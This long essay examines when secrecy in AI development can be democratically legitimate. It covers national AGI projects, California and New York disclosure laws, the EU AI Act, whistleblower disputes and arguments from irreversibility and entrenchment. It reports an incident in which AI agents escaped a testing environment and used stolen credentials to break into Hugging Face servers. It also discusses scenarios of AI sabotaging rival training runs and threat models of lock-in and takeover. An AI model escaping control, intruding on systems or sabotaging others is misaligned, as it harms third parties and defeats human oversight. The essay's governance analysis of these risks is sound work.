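In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a new Manhattan Project that would race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. This was the top recommendation of 32, according to MeriTalk. The Washington Times (2024) noted that the original Manhattan Project was a secret wartime project. But the commission made its proposal in public and asked Congress to establish and fund the programme, whereas Roosevelt had started the original without asking Congress. Voters could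 therefore argue about whether to join such a race before it began.

A year later, President Trump announced the Genesis Mission. His order of 24 November, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but the effort is about using AI for science, and the order doesn't mention AGI. It tells the Department of Energy to combine federal supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train scientific models on it, and apply them to at least 20 problems in fields such as nuclear fusion and semiconductors.

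Anyone can read in the executive order what the Genesis Mission is for and which officials are responsible. The order applies the usual classification rules but doesn't specify what kinds of results officials expect to classify or why. It sets no end date, and the energy secretary must report on progress every year, but only to the president. Officials could easily correct this by publishing an unclassified version of the annual report that lists the types of information they are withholding.

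Hastings-Woodhouse describes in more detail how a government could run a centralized AGI project. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or veto key decisions, such as training a new model or giving an existing one more permissions. The intelligence committees have no such veto over covert action. Technical staff would report on the models at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind them grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones. Staff could object to a decision anonymously by having someone else argue their case, and the project would have to resolve the objection. Szilard's petition might have reached the secretary of war sooner under such a system.

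However, these reports would go to the board, executive officials and internal auditors. Citizens would have to trust people whose work they couldn't see, and a board can't learn from expertise in AI how much risk the public is willing to take. Adding legislators from both parties to the board would help, and so would publishing how many training runs it approved and refused each year.

A government with a declared project could also classify AI research done outside it to keep dangerous findings from spreading, a possibility Mark and Scher examine. They think Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts are unlikely to let agencies claim such a large power on their own. That fits Thompson's argument, since legislators would have to defend the secrecy openly. But such a law would restrict critics as well as officials. If a university researcher discovered that a type of model deceives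 its users, the government could classify her result, as the Army classified Szilard's petition. The law would need an exception that let researchers warn of a danger without explaining how to reproduce it.

A government could also declare a project and hide what people would most object to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a possible "US National Project" in which the American government races to build advanced AI and then establishes unilateral control over AI development worldwide. If the government had that aim but mentioned only science and economic growth, it would be like telling Americans that the NSA intercepts communications but not that it does so without the court orders the law requires. Officials might defend the omission by saying that other countries would resist if they knew the aim. Kant's large state could have said the same about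 annexing its neighbour, and under Luban's revision this defence fails if the resistance is at least partly justified.

So a declared project can meet the test. Its weakest point so far is its reasons for secrecy. A statute could fix this by stating the aims, listing what officials may classify and giving outsiders the power to check those officials.

### Overseers who can't explain the system

A check on an AI project can fail even when the overseers see everything. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls this problem the double black box in her 2025 book of that name, which she summarizes in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. Classification hides national security decisions from the public, and the officials who use AI to help make them often can't tell why a system recommended what it did.

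The US Defense Department uses AI to search thousands of hours of drone footage for possible threats. Suppose a system flags a lorry, an officer approves a strike, and the lorry turns out to have been carrying farm workers. A senator with full clearance could read the officer's order and see that the system flagged the lorry, but she might not be able to find out why, or even that it used AI. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, explains that members of Congress may not know which incidents to investigate, because they can't tell what made a weapon fail or whether analysts wrote an intelligence report with AI tools.

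This is a problem for any government that offers secret oversight in place of publicity. But overseers can judge a system by its results without understanding how it works. A health minister who knows no chemistry can still ask how many patients a drug has harmed. The senator could ask how many of the last thousand vehicles the system flagged were harmless, and whether officers ever overruled it. She would need test results and error records, so a law would have to require agencies to keep them.

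Deeks proposes a statute for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the law on covert action. She also proposes a joint committee of Congress with permanent expert staff, and wants "radical transparency" about how the executive intends to use such systems. The military would explain publicly why it uses AI in decisions and how it ensures that this is legal. Her proposal is close to second-order publicity, since the explanation could be public while the targets stayed secret.

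Patel supports more reporting but doubts that the covert action model fits. A president can sign a finding for a particular operation, whereas an AI system on a battlefield may run all day and make thousands of recommendations. Congress could deal with this by requiring approval for each system and each new use of it. Patel also worries that the public explanations could be boilerplate. But she points out that Congress has already made the government review important opinions of the secret surveillance court for release, and that the published versions taught people a good deal about how surveillance works. Agencies could probably say more about their AI than they do.

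### Programmes that nobody acknowledges

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) considered what a government might do if it decided that a huge engineering effort could produce AGI within a few years. Computing can be spread over many sites, and officials could secretly support private companies, so the effort wouldn't need a central government site like Los Alamos. They estimated that it would cost about $80 billion a year, based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, each of which took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP at its peak.

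Such a sum would be hard to hide today. It is more than the National Intelligence Program received in 2025, so including it there would more than double a total the government has to publish. Officials would have to scatter the money across other budgets, as the War Department did with "Expediting Production". Levin and Maas also expected a secret project to cause rumours, because AI researchers talk to one another, and in 2020 they knew of no credible rumours. An agency that secretly took over a company's finished model could hide both the spending and the work more easily, since it would need less money and fewer people.

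An unacknowledged programme fails the test because its existence is secret. As a result, officials can't publicly defend the secrecy, which they deny, and voters can't find out who approved it. The obvious fix is to acknowledge the programme, which makes it a declared project.

The case for hiding the existence of an AI programme is weaker than it was for the bomb project. Acknowledging the bomb project would have revealed to Germany that a bomb might be possible, but admitting that the United States is trying to build advanced AI would reveal no comparable secret. Trump has already declared in a published order that the country is in a race for "global technology dominance" in AI. A particular discovery might deserve secrecy, as the graphite measurements did, but the government could classify it without hiding the project.

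Officials might also fear that a rival would sabotage a project it knew about. Barnett and Scher take this possibility seriously and describe a world where countries hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to interfere with them. But they think such a world would be stable only if countries could see what their rivals were doing. Rivals would have to guess what a hidden programme was doing, and they might guess wrong. In any case, a declared project could keep its sites and its progress secret.

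If officials still refused to acknowledge the programme, they could at least brief the intelligence committees fully. Pozen would find that less objectionable than telling nobody, but there would still be no public decision.

### What trade secrecy permits

A company could object that Thompson's argument doesn't apply to it, because its managers aren't democratic officials. A bakery doesn't need a vote to keep its bread recipe secret. Trade secret law protects the recipe from a rival who bribes an employee for it, and legislatures passed that law openly.

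But trade secret law only covers who may take or use the recipe without permission. If the bread contains nuts, the law can still require a warning on the label, even if the bakery says its ingredients are secret. Similarly, trade secrecy protects an AI company's training methods from competitors, but it doesn't give the company a right to expose the public to a serious danger without telling anyone. A model that could break into a hospital's computers concerns the hospital too, even though the method used to train it may be the company's own business.

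A public statute could supply the missing authority. Legislators would debate what companies may hide about their internal models, from whom and for how long, and would appoint someone to check. A licensing system of the kind Mark and Scher discuss would go further, because the government would have to approve a model's training or release, much as it issues permits to build and run nuclear reactors. Citizens would then have accepted, through their representatives, a type of risk as well as the secrecy around it, but not anything the company did outside its licence.

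### Disclosure duties for internal models

California has gone part of the way with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has been in force since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it involves certain kinds of behaviour, such as a model escaping its developer's control, and could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

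A company must publish a report on a model only when it deploys that model, which the law defines as making it available for others to use. Letting outsiders use a model mainly to test it doesn't count. While a model stays inside the company, the company owes the public nothing specific about it. The company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The office must keep these summaries confidential, and the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law. The statute doesn't require a summary to list every internal model.

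The California constitution requires legislators who limit access to official records to explain why. The statute therefore includes a finding that the summaries might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This is a fairly pure example of second-order publicity, since elected representatives openly debated and defended a rule that lets companies' reports stay secret.

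It has gaps, though. The finding covers harmless summaries as well as dangerous ones, and there is no date after which the public may read them. A company that removes something from a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years, but it doesn't have to publish the original afterwards. As training becomes more efficient, companies will also be able to build more powerful models without reaching the computing threshold. From January 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

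New York's RAISE Act will require similar quarterly summaries starting on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act will let the state office share the summaries with other agencies. California's law expressly lets officials pass reports of serious incidents to the legislature, but it has no provision on sharing the summaries of internal risk.

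The European Union's AI Act relies more on direct disclosure to regulators than on publication. The law firm DWT (2025) contrasts its duties with similar ones in California, which require public reports. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages before the legal rules, says that the duties shouldn't apply to a model used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that a company uses only for its own research could therefore be exempt.

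California's duty was therefore the clearest of these in December 2026, but it may not last. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an order in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard".

### Claude Mythos Preview and a model nobody announces

Companies can also disclose more than the law requires. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and was restricting access to it because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Selected organizations could use it to secure their own software.

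This was a shallow secret, because people knew that the model existed, roughly what it could do and why they couldn't have it. The reason was also specific enough to dispute. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. That month Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards.

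Anthropic did worse on process because it alone decided who would get the model. A hospital whose software supplier wasn't given access had no public body to appeal to. Still, the hospital knew that such models now existed and could press its supplier to fix flaws faster.

Suppose another company trains an equally capable model, uses it internally and never mentions it. The hospital has no reason to hurry, and outside researchers can't ask whether the company is guarding the model well enough. California might receive a summary of the risks, but the hospital would never see it.

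The second company fails the test because it hides the existence of its model. A legislature could fix this without exposing trade secrets by requiring companies to list their most capable internal models in a public register, like the one Swedish government departments keep of their documents. An entry might record that the company has a model with advanced hacking ability, when the company began using it and who has reviewed it. The company might object that an entry would attract thieves, and it could be right, but spies already have good reason to watch the leading AI companies, and Anthropic judged that it could announce Mythos and still restrict access to it.

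### The OpenAI dismissals

A register would depend on companies describing their models honestly, so someone would have to check the descriptions. California protects employees responsible for managing serious AI risks if they report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list doesn't include independent evaluators. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and three of its safety researchers clashed over what employees could tell an independent evaluator.

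In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and it published a detailed report in late August. Around the start of October OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company's first explanation was that they had violated its protocols (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

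Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time. If conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get people fired, they argued, everyone at the company was "left guessing where the line is". Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation. He said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which he considered his job. They also wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

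OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). It called the matter a breach of trust and said it had not dismissed the researchers over safety concerns or for speaking out, but gave no details. The researchers also feared that OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment, which the company denied (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

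Both accounts could be partly true. An evaluator can't investigate unless employees tell it things the public doesn't know, but a company has good reason to stop employees from sharing some information, such as details that would help someone steal a model. Outsiders don't know what the three researchers shared or exactly what the policy said, so they can't tell whether the researchers broke a clear rule or OpenAI changed it.

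OpenAI could publish the policy without revealing the information it protects. The policy could state what kinds of information evaluators may see, who approves exceptions and who settles disagreements. Employees would then know what they could share, and the public could object if the rules were too strict. A statute could also protect employees who talk to an approved evaluator, provided that the evaluator keeps technical details confidential. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to keep its model pause in place until independent oversight exists.

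Evaluators can also show readers how far to rely on them. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for a review of one of its risk reports, including a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tries to mark where its conclusions depend on evidence readers can't see. This answers a small part of Sagar's complaint that citizens can't judge overseers who work in secret, though readers still can't check the evidence. A company that can choose its evaluators and limit what they see still has a good deal of control over the result, so a law would have to guarantee the evaluators' access.

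### Hidden use of a finished system

Suppose a company builds a system that can break into almost any computer. Its directors become convinced that rival companies will soon lose control of their models, so they secretly have the system corrupt the rivals' training runs. Even if they are right about the danger, they have made a decision for everyone, and nobody outside the boardroom knows there was a decision to make.

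California's statute may not cover this. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, but the directors are supervising closely. Ordinary laws against hacking would apply, but they could be enforced only if someone discovered the hacking.

More openness wouldn't be enough to fix the arrangement. If the directors announced in advance that they would sabotage dangerous rivals, and published their reasons and voting procedure, they would have disclosed everything that second-order publicity requires. They would still have no right to carry out the sabotage, because no voter chose them and no law gave them the decision. Officials who publish a rule on secrecy give citizens a chance to reject it through their representatives, whereas the directors would only be informing people of their plans.

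A government is better placed, because it has a procedure for obtaining authority. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national project to plan from the start how it would use a decisive advantage over other countries without violence or taking away their sovereignty, but accepts that this may be impossible. Congress could debate such uses in public and permit some of them, requiring notice to its committees as it does for covert action. The permission would have to be narrow, because voters would learn almost nothing about what they were accepting from a law that let the president use the system for any important foreign policy objective. Even a narrow law would carry the authority only of Americans.

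With such a law, however, the people who built the system would no longer be acting on their own judgement, so the fourth arrangement can't meet the test without giving up the feature that defines it. Directors who discover a real emergency can take their evidence to officials with the authority to act. If there is no time even for that, they can hope at most for what Mokrosinska calls vindication, and they would have to tell people what they had done.

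## Whether worldwide and irreversible stakes defeat the test

A declared AI project with a good statute could meet Thompson's test and still affect people worldwide in ways nobody could undo. When a finance minister chooses the wrong exchange rate, most of the damage falls on one country, and its voters can replace him and change the rate. There are four arguments that a test suited to the minister's case fails when the stakes are worldwide and irreversible.

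### Irreversibility

1. Citizens who can't judge a secret policy beforehand must be able to judge it afterwards.
2. Judging it afterwards gives them control only if someone can still correct a mistake.
3. Some decisions about very powerful AI would leave nothing to correct.
4. Citizens therefore have no control over such a decision if officials make it in secret.

People may have already faced a decision of this kind in 1942, when Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the air or the oceans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) describes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* how Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, notified his superior and ordered further calculations. The calculations indicated that an explosion wouldn't ignite either, and the first nuclear test confirmed this.

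American scientists got a later calculation wrong. In 1954, while secretly preparing to test a new type of bomb, they predicted an explosion of four to eight megatons. The actual explosion was 15 megatons. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. If the earlier calculation had contained an error like this and the air could have burned, nobody would have survived to read the file.

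A hypothetical calculation shows why larger stakes don't make later review more useful. Suppose a secret decision is mistaken with probability p, a mistake causes a loss of L, and disclosure lets people recover a share r of that loss. On average, later review recovers p × r × L.

| Illustration | p | L | r | Average loss before recovery (p × L) | Average recovery (p × r × L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
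| A wasteful subsidy | 10% | $10 billion | 80% | $1 billion | $800 million |
| A badly handled banking crisis | 10% | $1 trillion | 10% | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| An irreversible change worldwide | 10% | $100 trillion | 0% | $10 trillion | $0 |

The stakes in the last row are ten thousand times those in the first, but later review recovers nothing because r is zero. Raising L further wouldn't change that.

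That leaves deterrence, which works by lowering p. If the prospect of disclosure made officials careful enough to reduce p from 10 to 9 per cent, the average loss in the last row would fall by $1 trillion, so even weak deterrence could be worth having. But the prospect may not deter officials much, because a bad enough failure would leave no one to judge them afterwards.

A check before the decision doesn't depend on r. A reviewer who stopped one mistaken decision in four, without stopping any good ones, would save an average of $2.5 trillion in the last row. One reply to the argument, then, is that its first premise is too strong. A parliament that votes to flood a valley for a reservoir can't bring the villages back, but the vote can still be democratic because people argued about the plan first. If a public law described an irreversible use of AI clearly enough for citizens to accept or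 reject it, they would have some control even if the details stayed secret.

Most of the steps in an AI project are also easier to reverse than the last one. A government can shut down a data centre or delete a model, so it could work in secret for a while and disclose the project before doing anything irreversible. But it is hard to know which step is the last reversible one. Bostrom writes, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." Deleting a model doesn't erase what its builders learned or any stolen copies.

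The irreversibility argument therefore succeeds against officials who offer later disclosure in place of approval. It doesn't defeat a test that requires approval first.

### Entrenchment

A decision might be easy to reverse in principle while the people who made it have the power to stop anyone from reversing it.

1. Citizens control officials who keep secrets because they can vote them out, change the law or force them to disclose.
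2. Very powerful AI could help the people who control it to resist all of this.
3. If a secret programme succeeds, citizens may therefore lose control of it before they learn that it exists.

A president who loses an election and refuses to leave needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to obey him, and many might refuse. If AI systems did most of their work, he would need far fewer willing people. A proposal for new international institutions, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), warns that a national AI project would concentrate power that someone could misuse to undermine democracy. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of "bad lock-in" from an American national project as high. Bad lock-in means that the world could get stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

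Existing emergency law may not offer much protection. Mokrosinska cites the political theorist William Scheuerman's observation that constitutional emergency clauses mostly set out procedures and barely define what counts as an emergency, so the executive largely decides. She adds that judges tend to defer to the executive in a crisis. A president with a decisive AI system could claim that the system had created the emergency.

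However, a publicly known project could produce the same president. The danger comes from concentrated control, and the remedy is to divide control before the system becomes powerful. A law could give separate digital keys to the president, a court and a committee led by the opposition, and require all three to agree before anyone used the system for certain purposes. Citizens could debate who should hold the keys without learning how the system works.

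This reply seems right for a declared project, provided that the keys limit what the president can do and nobody keeps an unlocked copy. It fails for an unacknowledged programme, because people can't demand a share of control over something they have never heard of. If an official promises to tell them once the programme has succeeded, they have to trust that he can still be held to that promise.

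### Scope

Even a country with perfect control over its own government might lack the right to decide for everyone else.

1. People should have a say in decisions that affect them.
2. A worldwide, irreversible change would affect everyone.
3. A national vote gives a say only to that nation's citizens.
4. One nation's citizens therefore can't authorize the change, however openly they debate the secrecy around it.

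Political theorists call the first premise the all-affected principle. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates it with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms. Even if every American supported him, the people in the path of the storms would have no say.

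The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on any decision that might affect them. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), he explains that democracies could once ignore this because people dealt mostly with those who lived nearby, so letting neighbours vote together came close to letting everyone affected vote. He thinks that trade, war and other long-distance dealings mean it no longer does.

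Many people find this absurd. The American political scientist Robert Dahl thought the principle was probably the best general one available, but he noticed that it seemed to support a friend's joking suggestion that Latin Americans should vote in US elections. The main alternative is the all-subjected principle, under which only people bound by a state's laws have a claim to help make them. A Kenyan exporter may lose business when the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, but the Federal Reserve doesn't order her to do anything.

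Goodin replies that states do claim authority over foreigners abroad. They reserve the right to prosecute anyone, anywhere, who counterfeits their currency or plans certain acts of terrorism. This is a fair point about those laws, but it may not justify giving foreigners a vote on much beyond counterfeiting and terrorism.

Other critics doubt that votes are what foreigners need. Fung and Gray summarize the philosopher Anna Stilz's objection that outsiders with votes could stop a community from governing itself by its own values. She also points out that a small group with votes may still lose, and that a worldwide electorate might lack the information and news media to vote well. These are good reasons to protect people through rights as well as ballots. The 1954 bomb test spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The people it poisoned surely objected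 mainly to being poisoned, and a vote in American elections would have done little to remedy that.

Pozen remarks in a footnote that a government has a lesser duty to inform foreigners than citizens, even when the secret harms the foreigners more directly. He mainly has in mind the targets of hostile action, and it would be odd if the CIA had to warn a prime minister that it planned to assassinate him. But most people affected by a worldwide change wouldn't be targets, and the need to hide a plan from an enemy doesn't explain why a farmer in a neutral country should have no say in it.

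The two principles lead to the same conclusion about the most ambitious use of AI, the worldwide control that Barnett and Scher imagine a US national project seeking. If the American government could tell a laboratory in India which models to train and punish it for disobeying, it would be ruling Indians as well as affecting them. Indians would then have a claim even under the narrower principle, so its defenders can't use it to dismiss the scope argument in this case.

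The scope argument doesn't show that secrecy is the problem. Even if Americans learned every detail and voted for the project by a large majority, they wouldn't have authorized it on behalf of Indians. Thompson's test concerns what a government owes its own citizens. Passing it is necessary, but the government still needs a further justification for imposing the result on other people.

### Generality

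The last argument starts from the fact that Thompson's citizens approve only a kind of secret.

1. When citizens approve a type of act, they authorize only acts that they could have expected it to include.
2. They couldn't have expected an act without any precedent.
3. When they approve secret AI research, they therefore don't authorize an unprecedented use of what it produces.

As with the wartime radiation experiments, it matters what notice people had. A law that permits "secret research on advanced AI" gives notice that officials will hide designs and test results, but not that they will use the finished system to disable another country's missiles.

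The second premise is doubtful, because people can expect things that have never happened. Few Americans in 1940 could have debated the atomic bomb, but writers have published detailed accounts of what a government might do with very powerful AI. Barnett and Scher base their account of a national project on earlier ones by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. A legislature could go through such accounts, permit or forbid each use, and forbid any use it hadn't considered.

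Some acts would still surprise everyone. The argument is right that nobody has authorized those, but Thompson can agree. On his view, officials who discover a new kind of act would have to publicly defend keeping it secret, even if they already had permission for the research.

Coming back takes time and may tell a rival what officials have discovered. Defenders of secrecy think this could itself be catastrophic.

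### How high stakes raise the cost of disclosure

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

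He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard discovers this in the 1930s and wants other physicists to stop publishing. Few will listen unless he tells them why, which would spread the secret. Even if he persuades the US government to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, it can't explain the ban in any detail without creating what Bostrom calls an information hazard, a danger that comes from spreading true information.

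This is a harder case for Thompson than the broken cipher, where parliament could at least debate codebreaking in general. A government that closed every university physics department would have to give a reason, and saying that physics contains something dangerous would prompt thousands of clever people to look for it.

Rivals are another reason for secrecy, since they can copy a discovery once they know it works. Bostrom reports that without its spies the Soviet Union would have taken at most another year or two to build its bomb, so better secrecy might have extended the American lead by that much. A government might hope to use a similar lead in AI to make its system safe.

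A rival might also attack. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike, many of them on submarines. Before then, judging by its war plans, the United States had been much more inclined to strike first in a crisis. Bostrom imagines a world where submarines are easy to track, so whichever side attacks first escapes almost unharmed. Mutual fear could then start a war that neither side wanted. A government close to a decisive lead in AI might worry that announcing it would put its rivals in the same position, forced to attack soon or live at its mercy.

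If disclosure would cause the catastrophe, officials have a strong case for saying nothing. In her essay for the Blog of the APA, Mokrosinska grants that openness in government is not an unconditional good. An official could accept her whole theory, admit that he has no authority to act in secret, do so anyway, and hope that people will one day be glad.

Bostrom's own story gives reasons to doubt that this would work. The ban on physics fails because students guess the secret, an opponent of the ban publishes it, and scientists abroad discover it themselves. He concludes that a world with such a technology would need much more effective policing and global governance, perhaps including surveillance of everyone. A government could hardly set that up without people noticing. An information hazard can therefore justify hiding a recipe, and in an extreme case even the reason for a ban, but it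 is a much weaker reason for hiding that the government has taken on new powers.

The danger of attack doesn't clearly favour secrecy either, because rivals who have to guess at a project's progress might attack over a lead that doesn't exist. Barnett and Scher add that a balance based on threats of sabotage would need security strong enough to keep dangerous models from terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments see each other's progress.

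Officials also tend to overestimate the harm from disclosure. The legal scholar Mark Fenster, whom Mokrosinska cites, used the WikiLeaks and Snowden disclosures to test the government's claims that secrecy was necessary, and found that the results didn't support them. None of those documents contained anything like instructions for making a nuclear bomb at home, so his finding is only weak evidence about the extreme case, but it is a reason to want a second opinion before accepting an official's forecast.

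The hope of vindication is even weaker when the stakes are worldwide and irreversible, because it depends on a community that looks back without regret. A bad enough outcome may leave no community to ask. If the act succeeds but those responsible control the schools, the news and the AI systems that people consult, approval fifty years later may only show how well that control worked.

### The unilateralist's curse

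The official who expects vindication is usually not the only person who could act. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several agents who want only the common good and can each take a step that would affect all the others. If each follows its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because one overly optimistic agent is enough for it to happen.

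Suppose five organizations could each secretly use an AI system to sabotage every other AI project, and that doing so would be a disaster. Each studies the question honestly and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With ten organizations it is about 65 per cent. Real organizations read the same research and would often make the same mistakes, which lowers these figures. They also have selfish motives, which would probably raise the figures.

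Secrecy makes the problem worse. The fifth organization has good evidence that it is making a mistake only if it knows that the other four considered the sabotage and rejected it. An organization that hides its plans also avoids hearing from anyone who could correct it.

The unilateralist's curse can apply to disclosure too. If fifty people know how to make a dangerous virus and any of them can publish the method, it stays secret only if even the least worried of them chooses not to publish. This is awkward for Sagar, who relies on individual leakers to expose abuses. The curse is a reason to decide together both whether to act and whether to publish.

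Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. A reply on an internet forum, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that they concede the historical record doesn't clearly support the principle. This is a fair objection to applying it everywhere, since a scientist who waited for colleagues to agree might never publish anything new. But the record contains only mistakes that humanity survived, so it provides little evidence about how often people should act alone when one mistake would be final, which is where the principle seems most reasonable.

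### Public approval before an irreversible step

Several changes could tighten Thompson's test against these arguments. The simplest is to let a government keep its research secret but require a public vote before it does anything irreversible, such as handing control of its nuclear weapons to an AI system. This answers the irreversibility argument directly. It also helps with the generality argument, because legislators would vote on a particular act.

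The debate that the revised test requires would slow a government down and warn its rival. If the government is six months ahead and the debate takes three, it loses half its lead. The debate would also reveal roughly what the system can do, just when the rival might be tempted to attack. Some plans, such as secretly disabling another country's missiles, would fail if they were debated first, and the revised test would forbid them unless legislators had openly approved that kind of act beforehand.

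If the project's managers decide which steps are irreversible, they will be tempted to call almost everything reversible. An independent panel could decide instead, and treat doubtful steps as irreversible. It might conclude that training certain models is already such a step, because a model could escape or thieves could copy it. The vote would then have to come before training, when there would be less to tell citizens and less reason to keep it secret.

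Congress could enforce the rule by withholding money and making it a crime to act without approval. Neither measure would stop a government that already had an overwhelming system, so the rule works only if control is divided before then, as the entrenchment argument also requires.

### Secrecy that ends when a model becomes capable enough

A law could also tie the end of secrecy to what the AI can do. A fixed ten-year limit would let a project that built an overwhelming system in its second year hide it for another eight. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* applies a similar idea to oversight. The project's board would approve "red lines" on how much authority AI systems may have, and oversight would increase as the systems became better at speeding up AI research.

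Applied to secrecy, the law might require officials to announce, within 30 days, that a model has become able to do most of the project's research without human help, though they could still withhold the design. This is the best answer to the entrenchment argument, because citizens would learn that the balance of power was about to change while they could still do something about it.

But the announcement would tell thieves when the model had become worth stealing. Officials might delay the test, or stop training just short of the threshold and gain the same ability another way. A model might also have a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for, so the law would need a fixed date as well.

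Enforcement would depend on testers whom the project couldn't dismiss or keep away from its models. The law could also declassify the model's general abilities when the 30 days ran out. Prosecutors would then have no case against an employee who told a newspaper about them.

### Disclosure to an international body

Neither of these changes gives foreigners a say. A government could partly address this by reporting to an international body, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes such a body, an AI project run by the United States and its allies, and a treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

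The proposal accepts that beyond a certain stage, a national project would mean one country making decisions for all of humanity. An allied project would raise fewer such concerns, because several democratic governments would be accountable for it, but it would also be less secure. Its legitimacy would still be limited, because if ten democracies agreed to a worldwide change, most of the world's people would have had no part in the decision.

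A body with nearly every country as a member would have wider scope, but disclosing secrets to it would be riskier. Inspectors could leak designs, and some would report to governments that the disclosing country regards as enemies. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz reviews, similarly found that countries needed a good deal of trust to share the more complex nuclear safety technologies, because doing so risked exposing sensitive information. To limit the risk, a government could tell the body what its systems can do and what it plans to do with them, and let inspectors confirm this without copying the models.

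The public would also have to rely again on overseers bound to secrecy, many of them now appointed by undemocratic governments. The body could reduce this problem by publishing how many projects it had inspected, which governments had refused it access and whether it had objected to anything.

Rivals may not agree to such a body. According to Hatz, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. In their view, the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI without some shared idea of what a stable balance would look like. A country that believes it is winning has little reason to wait for such an agreement.

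Barnett and Scher want countries to build the means of monitoring and stopping dangerous AI work before they agree on whether to use them. The most practical way to put pressure on governments may be through the supply of advanced chips, which several of the proposals Hatz reviews treat much as nuclear treaties treat uranium. Countries that make the chips, or the machines for producing them, could refuse to sell to any government that kept inspectors out. This could work against a country that has to import chips, but it would be much harder to use against the United States, which designs most of the leading chips and is also the most likely location of the project inspectors would want to see.
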